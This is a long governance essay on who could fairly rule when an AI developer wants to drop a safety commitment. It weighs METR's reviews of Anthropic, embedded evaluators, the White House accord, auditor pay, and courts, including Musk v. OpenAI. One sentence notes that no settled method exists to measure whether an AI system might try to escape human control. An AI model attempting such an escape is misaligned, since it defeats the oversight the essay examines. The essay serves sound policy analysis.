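An arbiter in METR's position might have refused a request that was safe to grant if it had ruled only on the case the developer presented. Using its own evidence, it would have granted the request, but developers would have learned that a poor argument was good enough. The practical answer is to send the argument back for correction, and METR did expect Anthropic to revise the public report. But customers had been using the model for about three months by then, so the correction could only improve the record.

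An arbiter would probably need at least as much evidence as METR gathered for an earlier review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists that evidence, which included five passages missing from the public version of a report, a draft internal critique and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Two reviews of the August 2026 Risk Report followed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it but did neither. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much deeper access. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed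 an early-warning threshold. That disagreement matters because many safety commitments apply only once a model crosses a threshold, so a developer that judges its own models can avoid a commitment without having to justify abandoning it.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", report incidents and assess how the company trains its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving a METR team this access. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

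Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic can't veto the publication of their analysis (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026). Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

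METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say how far they depended on redacted evidence. This is a reasonable compromise when the information really does need to stay secret, but the public has to trust METR's judgement about evidence that METR itself says had several plausible interpretations.

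Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it lacks independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

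METR's disclosure doesn't show that its judgements are biased, and its May review wasn't flattering. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors governments place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, while Anthropic can end METR's access. METR would then lose most of its influence over the company. A reviewer in that position may be tempted to hold back a serious objection in case a worse problem comes up later.

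The researcher Ajeya Cotra doubts that auditors have much to verify yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider can cleanly confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor can confirm that a safeguard blocked 97% of attacks in a test, but can't confirm as cleanly that the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers could reduce this problem by writing commitments that depend on results an outsider can reproduce.

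Someone might also steal a developer's secrets from reviewers who have deep access. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems in May. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. This risk is a legitimate reason for a developer to limit how many outsiders hold its confidential file, though a developer could also use it as an excuse to keep the file from critics.

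### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. They agreed to monitor their models, give safety staff enough authority, hire independent auditors and have a board committee review the results. Basu (2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

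The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

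All of this remains voluntary, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported in the autumn that the White House was considering making the accord legally binding. The published deadlines set a date for hiring auditors but not for finishing the audits. They also leave open what standard the auditors will apply, whether they will publish anything and what a company must do if it fails. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract on December 31 with a firm that reports to it privately a year later. The deadlines also don't give the auditor or the board committee a say in whether a company may drop another promise.

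| Arrangement | Checks compliance | Reviews the risk argument | Rules on an excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's yearly review of procedure | Yes | No | No |
| Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Only in passing | Yes | No |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Probably | Unspecified | No |

### An industry body, and a scale for audits

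Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, went further in a July 2026 essay and proposed a US-led standards body, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), for testing advanced models. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since discussed a body that would test models before release.

FINRA is a private, nonprofit organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it. It inspects them and can fine them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and approves most of its rules.

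An AI body with similar powers could write one rule for all its members on when a rival's release excuses a missing safeguard. If the rival were also a member, the body could demand its test results, which no auditor hired by a single developer can do. However, the discussions that Rubio-Licht describes are about testing models, not deciding whether developers may break their promises.

FINRA has power over brokers because the law requires them to join. A voluntary AI body would risk losing members after unwelcome verdicts. FINRA is also funded largely by its members' fees, and it has had serious failures. A review its board commissioned in 2009 found that it had missed repeated warnings about Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud. The members of an AI body might all prefer a lenient rule on excuses for abandoning commitments, since each could expect to need such an excuse eventually.

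Musk suggested that leading companies, including Chinese ones, test each other's models. These companies have the expertise, but each gains if a competitor's model stays off the market, so their impartiality would be doubtful. OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives that would require leading developers to admit outside evaluators. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing changes little without other tools, such as a duty to fix the problems testers find.

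In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to confidential information. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous audits designed to withstand deception by the developer.

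The scale would make it harder for a company to call a brief visit an "audit". An arbiter could also use it to judge how much to rely on an auditor's findings. A short audit might establish that a safeguard exists, but a developer claiming that nobody has ever bypassed it would need to let auditors observe for longer. Brundage and colleagues address how well outsiders can verify a claim, but someone still has to decide whether a verified claim justifies abandoning a safety commitment.

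### When the company pays its auditor

In most industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor who reports bad news risks losing the client. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, and Andersen soon collapsed too. In response, Congress made independent directors responsible for hiring auditors and limited the other services auditors could sell to the same client. It also created a public body to inspect auditors' work, but companies still pay for their own audits.

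METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which would avoid the most obvious form of this problem, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. The problem is greater for Accenture, which announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell services based on Claude. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained for it. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it has a commercial interest in Claude's success.

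### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether changing how auditors are paid makes them more honest comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat requires many polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) describe the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

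The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff from independent agencies repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

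Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Their readings clustered just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives and not just their characters. Plants audited under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reduction.

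The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so they couldn't establish how much each contributed. There is good reason to think the three measures support one another. Suppose future contracts with a developer are worth $10 million to an auditor, and a critical report makes the auditor 30 percentage points more likely to lose them. Honesty then costs the auditor $3 million on average. If back-checks would expose a dishonest report one time in five, exposure has to cost the auditor more than $15 million to make honesty the better financial choice. If a central body assigns the next job whatever the auditor reports, honesty costs nothing, and a small penalty is enough to deter a dishonest report.

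### What would work for AI

Paying auditors from a common fund would be the easiest part to copy. The six companies in the White House accord could contribute to the fund, and a standards body or government agency could hire the auditors. No company could then reward an auditor for a favorable report or dismiss one for a critical report.

Random assignment needs a pool of auditors. Gujarat had many licensed firms, whereas few organisations can assess a leading AI model, and some of those specialise in one kind of danger. A new auditor would also spend weeks learning how a developer's systems work. It might be better to assign an auditor to a developer for two or three years, without letting either side end the arrangement early.

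Back-checks are the hardest part, because they would work best for compliance and for the facts behind an excuse, and much less well for the final judgement. In Gujarat a second team could put a probe into the same chimney. A second team can also repeat an attack on a safeguard or check a developer's reported test scores, but it can't measure the chance that a stranger will use the model to make a weapon next year. Two auditors could honestly disagree about that chance. In the earlier example, if back-checks exposed only one bad report in twenty, exposure would have to cost the auditor more than $60 million.

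Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator that could close a plant, which is presumably why more truthful readings led to cleaner air. An auditor of an American AI developer could be just as honest, but there might be nobody with the power to stop a release, in which case the audit would only inform the public.

The Gujarat auditors who reported false readings were mostly protecting their business. An AI auditor may instead share a developer's sincere belief that the world is safer if that company stays ahead. Paying auditors from a central fund wouldn't change that belief, but choosing auditors with different backgrounds might help.

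### The ten-day case

In the ten-day case, the developer has promised to wait until its safeguard passes an outside test, so an outsider already has a role. The organisation running that test would be the obvious one to ask about an early release, but it would also be under the most pressure. The developer could ask it to do two months of testing in a week, and a tester that hoped for more work might find a way to agree.

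An auditor who started from scratch would probably be too late. METR's two reviews of the August Risk Report appeared 67 and 83 days after the report, longer than it takes to get the safeguard ready for its test. A quicker opinion would be less certain. In June METR (2026) published a preliminary pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 based partly on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The tasks couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and METR wrote that a more confident assessment would require more time, tests and information from Anthropic.

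A team already inside the developer could do better. It would know the model and could spend the first few days attacking the interim safeguard. It could also check whether the evidence in the developer's file on the rival matched what executives were telling the board.

The auditor would also need access to the rival to know what it is doing. Such access is possible. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. But an auditor that learns one company's secrets in confidence can't simply use them to decide another company's case. Unless both companies had agreed to this beforehand, the auditor might know that an excuse was false and be unable to explain why.

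By the tenth day, the team might report that the interim safeguard stops most attacks and that the comparison with the rival is uncertain. The developer could release the model anyway, unless it had already promised to get the auditor's agreement first. Even then, its board could probably amend that promise.

Outside auditors have no sales to lose, so they can be more independent than a company's directors, but they are less independent if the developer chooses and pays them. They are probably the best technical judges outside the developers and the British institute, but they have no special authority on what a promise meant or how much a delay is worth. They can give an opinion within ten days only if they already have access.

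Independent auditors and outside reviewers are easy to capture at present, because a developer can pick an agreeable auditor, redact the evidence or end the contract. If a central body assigned and paid auditors, the developer could no longer pick the auditor or end the contract, but it could still redact the evidence unless the body also had the power to decide what stayed secret.

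## Courts

Unlike an auditor, a judge can order a developer to hand over its confidential file, make its executives testify under oath and punish it for ignoring a ruling. But judges can't start cases, and most of the people who would suffer if a developer wrongly abandoned a safety commitment have no right to sue.

### How an abandoned commitment reaches a court

In American federal courts, a plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury, already suffered or about to happen, that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Someone who fears that a stranger will use a model to make a weapon faces the same slightly higher risk as everyone else, and a judge would probably find that injury too speculative. The victims of an attack would have standing and could cite the broken commitment as evidence of carelessness, but their lawsuit would come long after the release.

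Before any attack, a plaintiff needs some particular relationship with the developer.

| Route | Who may sue | What they must prove | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Someone who made a deal with the developer | The commitment was a term of the deal and the developer broke it | Damages, occasionally performance |
| Promissory estoppel | Someone who relied on the promise | A clear promise, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss | Often only what the reliance cost |
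| Consumer protection | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and some customers | A statement likely to mislead customers about something they care about | An end to the deception, sometimes penalties or refunds |
| Securities law | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | A false or misleading statement that matters to investors | Damages or penalties |
| Charitable trust | The attorney general, trustees and some donors | The terms of the trust and a breach of them | Compliance, return of assets, removal of trustees |
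| Public-benefit duty | Stockholders with a large enough stake | The directors failed to balance profit and public purpose | Mostly orders to the directors |

### Contracts and reliance

A safety framework posted on a developer's website usually isn't a contract, because the developer gets nothing in exchange for it. If a customer or an investor gets the commitment written into an agreement, that party can sue if the developer breaks it, and can ask the court to order the developer to keep it if money would be an inadequate substitute.

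Employees might argue that the framework became part of their terms of employment, but the closest precedent went against employees. In 1986 Pacific Bell, a telephone company, told its managers that it would find them other jobs instead of laying them off, as long as no change materially affected its business plan. It ended the policy in 1992. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), California's Supreme Court held that an employer could end such a policy even if the specified change never happened, provided the policy had lasted a reasonable time and the employer gave reasonable notice and left vested benefits alone. Anthropic's pledge to pause lasted more than two years, so an employee suing over it would get much the same answer.

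Promissory estoppel protects people who relied on a promise without having a contract. A plaintiff would need the "tangible specifics" that Karnofsky had seen so little of. Suppose an engineer turned down a job paying $200,000 more because an executive assured her that Anthropic would pause at a certain threshold. If she proved it, a court might award her the $200,000, but it would be very unlikely to make Anthropic pause.

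### Deceiving customers and investors

Companies' privacy policies show how a voluntary promise can become enforceable. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices without proving that a company meant to deceive. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent, then rented it to marketers and rewrote its policy to allow this for information it already held. In 2012 Facebook accepted an FTC order that barred it from misrepresenting its privacy settings, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken that order.

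A safety commitment is harder to enforce this way. Gateway's customers had already handed over their information under the old promise, whereas a safety framework mostly governs models that nobody has bought yet. The statement must also matter to customers, and a promise that protects strangers may not matter to them. A developer that announces the change isn't deceiving anyone about its current policy, so a secret breach is far easier to challenge under this law than an open withdrawal.

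California once let private plaintiffs sue companies on behalf of the public, even if they had lost nothing themselves. Marc Kasky, an activist, sued Nike this way over its statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories, and in 2002 the state's Supreme Court let the case go ahead. Two years later, voters limited such suits to people who had lost money or property.

Selling shares to the public adds another group of possible plaintiffs. People who bought Anthropic's stock can sue over a materially false statement in the registration document without proving that anyone intended to deceive them. For later statements, they generally have to show intent or recklessness, and that the falsehood caused their loss. If a developer breaks a safety commitment and releases its model early, and its share price then rises, its investors have no loss to recover.

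Going public may do more good through disclosure. Stavros Gadinis, the law professor Ortutay interviewed, thinks the incentive to be transparent could be as powerful as other mechanisms in Anthropic's corporate structure, because investors will ask questions and the company will want their trust.

### Charitable and public-benefit duties

A charity's assets have to serve its purpose, and an attorney general can sue if they don't. California's Attorney General can also enforce the memorandum that OpenAI signed when it restructured. Courts restrict who else may sue, partly to protect charities from harassment by the public.

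Since Anthropic's public offering, a fairly small stockholder can sue over its public-benefit duties. Delaware requires stockholders bringing such a suit against a listed company to hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price of $83, $2 million worth is about 24,100 shares, and several stockholders can combine their holdings to reach the threshold. The duty itself is a bigger obstacle than the threshold, because directors can easily satisfy it.

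### Why vague wording weakens a claim

Nearly all these routes depend on a definite promise or a statement that could turn out to be false, and "We take safety seriously" is neither. Lawyers call such language puffery, and judges assume that reasonable people don't rely on it.

Hewlett-Packard promoted its code of ethics heavily after a scandal in 2006. Its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 over violations of the code, and stockholders sued. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected their claim because a code of ethics is inherently aspirational and doesn't imply that everyone follows it. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, a Texas judge let BP investors pursue a claim about where BP had said its safety system applied, because they alleged that the system didn't cover rigs owned by contractors, which could be checked.

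Anthropic's registration document describes the company's structure as "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility", which a plaintiff would struggle to prove false. Anthropic also tells investors that its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, which would be easy to disprove if untrue. Google put "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but Ortutay notes that the words were not legally binding.

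Phrasing a commitment as an opinion gives a company further protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about registration documents, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it proves wrong, but that it can mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. "We believe our safeguards are adequate" might therefore create liability if staff had just told executives that the safeguards were failing.

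A developer's right to amend a commitment weakens a plaintiff's case as much as vague wording does. A plaintiff can lose even when the promise is precise if the same document lets the developer change it at will. The threat of lawsuits also discourages clear commitments, because the developer that writes the clearest ones takes the greatest legal risk.

### Musk v. OpenAI

The leading case on an AI developer's founding promises is Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He sued in federal court in August 2024, arguing that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had taken his money for an open-source nonprofit and then turned the nonprofit into a closed, profit-making business. Zico Kolter testified in the case about delayed models.

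Musk soon asked for a preliminary injunction, an order preserving the status quo until trial, to stop OpenAI's conversion. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) rejected his request, partly because there were only emails and no contract or document setting terms for the gift. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found the emails suggestive, but some evidence implied that Musk had considered making OpenAI a for-profit. She called his chance of proving a charitable trust "a toss-up". Joseph Grundfest of Stanford, quoted in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), took her to mean that there might well be a trust but she needed more evidence.

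Musk's standing to sue depended on the claim. He couldn't sue over alleged self-dealing by directors, because the California statute reserves that claim for the Attorney General, current insiders and people the Attorney General authorises. He could sue over the charitable trust as its settlor, the person who created it by giving the money, even though he had donated through intermediaries. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the judge's fuller reasoning from January 2026. California courts had let donors enforce the terms of their gifts before, in one case over a university chair in heart surgery that UCLA had failed to fill properly.

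The same ruling shows how a court can use a company's internal files. A broken promise is fraud only if the person who made it never meant to keep it, which is usually very hard to prove. But Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private notes from November 2017, when he and Altman were reassuring Musk about the nonprofit. Brockman wrote that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". The judge thought a jury could read the notes as evidence of intent to deceive.

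No jury considered that question. Of Musk's 26 original claims, four against OpenAI were due for trial, according to an OpenAI filing (2026). He dropped the fraud claims days before the trial began, Mekelburg and Burnson (2026) reported in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*. He had already given up an implied contract claim. That left breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, the claim that OpenAI had unfairly kept a benefit at his expense.

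After a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring the trust claim, so it was too late if he knew, or should have known, of the alleged breach before August 2021. Altman had sent him the terms of a planned for-profit arm in August 2018, and in 2020 Musk had publicly complained that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. Musk said that the change was gradual and that he hadn't grasped its extent until 2023.

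The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding at once and dismissed the claims. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested he might find it hard to win. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and when Musk learned of the change is largely a factual matter. The higher court would review the judge's decision because the jury's verdict carries no formal weight on appeal, as the law professor Shari Diamond pointed out in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026).

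### What the case leaves open for safety promises

According to The Decoder (2026), the jurors in *Musk v. OpenAI* answered only the questions about time limits, so the case did not establish whether OpenAI made an enforceable promise or broke one. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk's donations were unconditional and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. The jurors did not rule on the second argument, which resembles the excuse that a rival's conduct justifies dropping a commitment.

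Safety was also peripheral to the dispute. The founders had agreed that it should be "a first-class requirement", but Musk claimed to have given his money on two conditions, that OpenAI stay open-source and that it remain a nonprofit. When his lawyer asked what the AI researcher Stuart Russell could discuss as an expert witness, the judge said existential risk was outside the scope of the trial.

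The ruling on standing is more useful, though one trial judge's view doesn't bind other courts. It helps charity donors who can point to a condition on their gift. It offers very little to employees who took a job because of a safety framework, and nothing to members of the public.

A person who sues at the first sign that a developer is weakening a safety commitment may not yet have an injury, but may miss the filing deadline by waiting until the change is unmistakable. This problem is worse because safety frameworks tend to loosen in steps. If California's two-year limit for unwritten obligations applied, a claim over Anthropic's narrowing of its security standard in May 2025 would expire in May 2027, and hardly anyone outside the company could yet show what harm the change had done.

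### When courts accept that circumstances have changed

Even if a plaintiff overcomes these obstacles and proves that the developer made a binding promise, the developer can argue that circumstances changed. Contract law has two doctrines for this defense, and courts apply both reluctantly.

Impracticability excuses a party when an event that both sides assumed wouldn't happen makes performance impossible or extremely burdensome, through no fault of that party. Extra expense is rarely enough. When the Suez Canal closed in 1956, a ship carrying wheat from Texas to Iran had to go around Africa, which added about $44,000 to a voyage priced at $306,000. In *Transatlantic Financing v. United States* (1966), the court refused to make the government pay the difference, because a 14% increase didn't make the voyage impracticable. A developer that has to wait fifty days can still perform its promise.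 It also can't easily claim it never expected competition, since several frameworks discuss that possibility.

Frustration of purpose is closer to the marginal-risk argument. In *Krell v. Henry* (1903), a man had hired rooms in London to watch Edward VII's coronation procession. The king fell ill, the procession didn't take place on the agreed days, and the court excused the man from paying the balance. The rooms were still available, but he no longer had a reason to use them. A developer could similarly argue that its safeguard would be pointless because the rival had already created the danger.

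The analogy has two weaknesses. First, courts require the purpose to fail almost completely, but a second unprotected model usually adds some danger to the first, so a commitment not to release it still serves some purpose. Second, the tenant in *Krell* asked to be excused because he had lost the benefit himself. A safety commitment benefits the public, so a developer asking for release is more like a landlord asking to be excused because the tenant would no longer enjoy the view.

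Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets a comparable rule for states. A state may invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if nobody foresaw the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of its consent, and the change radically transforms what it still has to do. It can't rely on a change that its own breach caused. Hungary made this argument after abandoning a joint project with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. It cited the end of communism, poorer economic prospects and new environmental knowledge. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1997, partly because the treaty already allowed the parties to adapt the project.

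The convention adds a procedure that AI developers could copy. A state that wants to withdraw must tell the other parties why and, except in special urgency, give them at least three months to object. Three months is longer than the delay in the ten-day case, so the procedure's effect would depend heavily on what counts as special urgency.

### Akorn v. Fresenius

Merger agreements contain the most carefully drafted excuses of this kind. Months may pass between signing and completion, so the agreement usually gives the buyer a right to withdraw if the target suffers a "material adverse effect". Delaware's courts first let a buyer use such a clause to escape a merger in *Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018).

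Fresenius, a German healthcare company, agreed in April 2017 to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, for about $4.3 billion. Akorn's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation then fell by 55% that year, largely because competitors unexpectedly entered its main markets. Anonymous letters also alleged that Akorn had falsified data, and investigators found serious problems. Fresenius terminated the agreement on 22 April 2018. Akorn sued the next day to make Fresenius complete the purchase.

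Fresenius had to prove that the damage was more likely than not real and serious enough to excuse it, which Delaware courts had long described as a heavy burden. The decline had to threaten the company's earning power over a period that earlier judges had measured in years rather than months. Judge Travis Laster found that Akorn's decline met this test because it had already lasted a full year and showed no sign of ending. He also found that the regulatory problems would cost roughly $900 million, about 21% of Akorn's value.

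The Akorn case involved 54 depositions, nearly 1,900 exhibits and sixteen live witnesses, seven of them experts, but it moved extremely fast by legal standards. The court held a five-day trial in July and ruled on 1 October, 161 days after Akorn sued. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the decision in December.

A developer held to the same standard would need evidence about its rival's model, not just a stated belief. It would probably fail if its complaint was fifty days of lost sales. *Akorn* also shows that competition doesn't automatically excuse anyone. The court treated the new competitors as a risk of Akorn's own business, which the contract left with Akorn, and a developer that makes a promise in a crowded market could reasonably bear the same risk. Merger lawyers list which events count and which don't, and a safety commitment could do the same. For example, it could provide that a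 rival's release never excuses a missing safeguard unless an agreed tester finds the two models equally capable.

### Making courts faster and better informed

A preliminary injunction is the usual answer to slowness. The plaintiff normally has to show likely success, irreparable harm without the order, a balance of hardships in its favour and a benefit to the public. Judge Richard Posner reduced the idea to a formula in 1986. In the terms of the earlier model of an arbiter's errors, a court should stop the release if

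P × H > (1 − P) × C

where P is the chance that the plaintiff is right, H is the harm from wrongly allowing the release and C is the loss from wrongly blocking it. With H at 100 and C at 20, the court should act whenever P exceeds one in six. But if the judge counts only the plaintiff's own harm, and the plaintiff is an investor who stands to lose 1, P has to exceed 95%. The strangers who would bear the rest appear only under the public interest, and the judge decides how much that weighs.

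Courts are usually more cautious than the formula. In Musk's case, the judge thought there was an even chance that a trust existed, and that if it did, the hardships and the public interest would favour him. She still refused the injunction because the burden of proof was so high. She ruled about three months after he requested the injunction. She offered a quick trial in the autumn of 2025, but it didn't start until April 2026, and OpenAI had completed its restructuring by then.

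A judge can issue a temporary restraining order more quickly, within a day. In federal court it normally lasts up to fourteen days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. Private plaintiffs usually have to provide security to cover the defendant's losses if the order proves mistaken. For the $500 million company in the earlier example, fifty days of sales from the new model came to about $6.8 million. Few employees or small nonprofits could put that up, though judges sometimes ask public-interest plaintiffs for much less.

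Federal judges who lack expertise can appoint their own expert, whom both sides may question, but they seldom do. In a survey that Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging published in 1993, only about a fifth of the judges had ever appointed one. The best-known example is the panel of four scientists that Judge Sam Pointer set up in 1996 to assess whether silicone breast implants caused disease. It reported in late 1998 that the evidence didn't support a link, and its independence gave the finding a credibility that the parties' paid witnesses lacked. Two years would be too slow for a decision about a model release, but a court that kept a list of vetted AI evaluators might get a preliminary opinion in weeks.

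Judges can also defer to people who know more about the subject. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training because it could harm whales. The Supreme Court lifted the two limits that the Navy challenged, relying heavily on senior officers' judgement that realistic training was vital. Deference means a court doesn't have to claim expertise it lacks, but it gives much of the decision to whoever the court defers to. If a court deferred to the developer, the developer would largely be judging itself. It would make more sense for the judge to defer to a government institute or an independent tester on the technical facts, but still decide what the promise meant and whether the developer's excuse satisfied it.

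### The ten-day case

Suppose the developer in the ten-day case made its promise only in a published framework, then amended the framework on the first day and announced the change. A customer who sued would have trouble showing that the promise was part of any deal, and an investor would have trouble showing a loss. The case would probably end before a judge heard anything about the rival's model.

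Suppose a large customer's contract included the promise and allowed the developer to change it only with the customer's consent. The customer could ask for a restraining order before day 10. An order that took effect on day 10 and ran for the full 28 days would expire on day 38, about three weeks before the safeguard was ready for its test. The customer would need a preliminary injunction to cover those weeks, and the court would first seriously examine the developer's excuse at the injunction hearing.

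A court could also demand evidence from the rival, which a board, a trust or an ordinary auditor can't do. The rival would object that its safeguards were trade secrets, and the judge could let only outside lawyers and experts see the evidence. A rival in China would probably ignore the demand. Press reports wouldn't replace the missing evidence, because judges distrust them. When Musk's company xAI offered three news articles as proof that OpenAI had told investors not to fund competitors, the court gave them little weight. A full trial at the pace of *Akorn* would produce a ruling around day 162, more than three months after the safeguard was due for its test.

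Courts are the most independent of the arbiters. A federal judge must step aside from a case if she owns even one share in a party, although a *Wall Street Journal* investigation in 2021 found that 131 judges had broken that rule. Courts know the least about AI, but they are better than anyone else at establishing what a promise required and whether a witness is telling the truth. They are slow, except when they issue a temporary emergency order based on limited evidence.

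Courts are also hard for a developer to influence. Federal judges serve for life, and a developer can't choose which of them hears its case. Judges publish their reasons, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California invited the public to listen live on its *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026) page. A developer has more influence over whether a dispute reaches a judge, since it can require customers and employees to use private arbitration. It can also move its legal home to a state with more favorable law. After Tesla and several other companies left Delaware, the state's legislature in 2025 made it harder for stockholders to challenge deals with controlling owners.

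## Dividing the decision among several judges

Every arbiter does badly on at least one of the four tests, but they don't all fail in the same place.

| Arbiter | Independence | Expertise | Speed | Resistance to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, under a self-judging clause | None, because it gains from the release | Knows its own model best, but not its rival's | Can rule the same day | None, because it already serves its own interests |
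| Board or safety committee | Limited, because its members help govern the company | A few members can challenge technical claims | Can meet within a day or two | Weak, because mostly company directors choose its members |
| Trust that elects directors | Good, because trustees own no stock | Modest, because trustees are mostly generalists | Days, or about a month with outside review | Uneven, because the board can delete the trustees' veto |
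| Government institute or regulator | Free of sales pressure, but exposed to politics | Strong in the British institute, patchy elsewhere | Slow unless it already has access | Fair, because a developer can lobby officials but not dismiss them |
| Independent auditor | Doubtful when the developer pays | Strong on technical tests | Days if already inside the company, otherwise months | Weak, because the developer can end the contract |
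| Court | Strongest, because judges have no stake | Weak on AI, strong on promises and testimony | Slow, apart from emergency orders | Strong, because a developer can't choose its judge |

A developer could therefore get a better decision by assigning different parts of it to different arbiters, but each additional arbiter adds another way for the process to stall.

### Which arbiter suits which part

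Finding the facts takes expertise and access, so it suits auditors who already work inside the developer and a government institute that tests several companies' models. They don't have to decide whether those facts justify abandoning the commitment.

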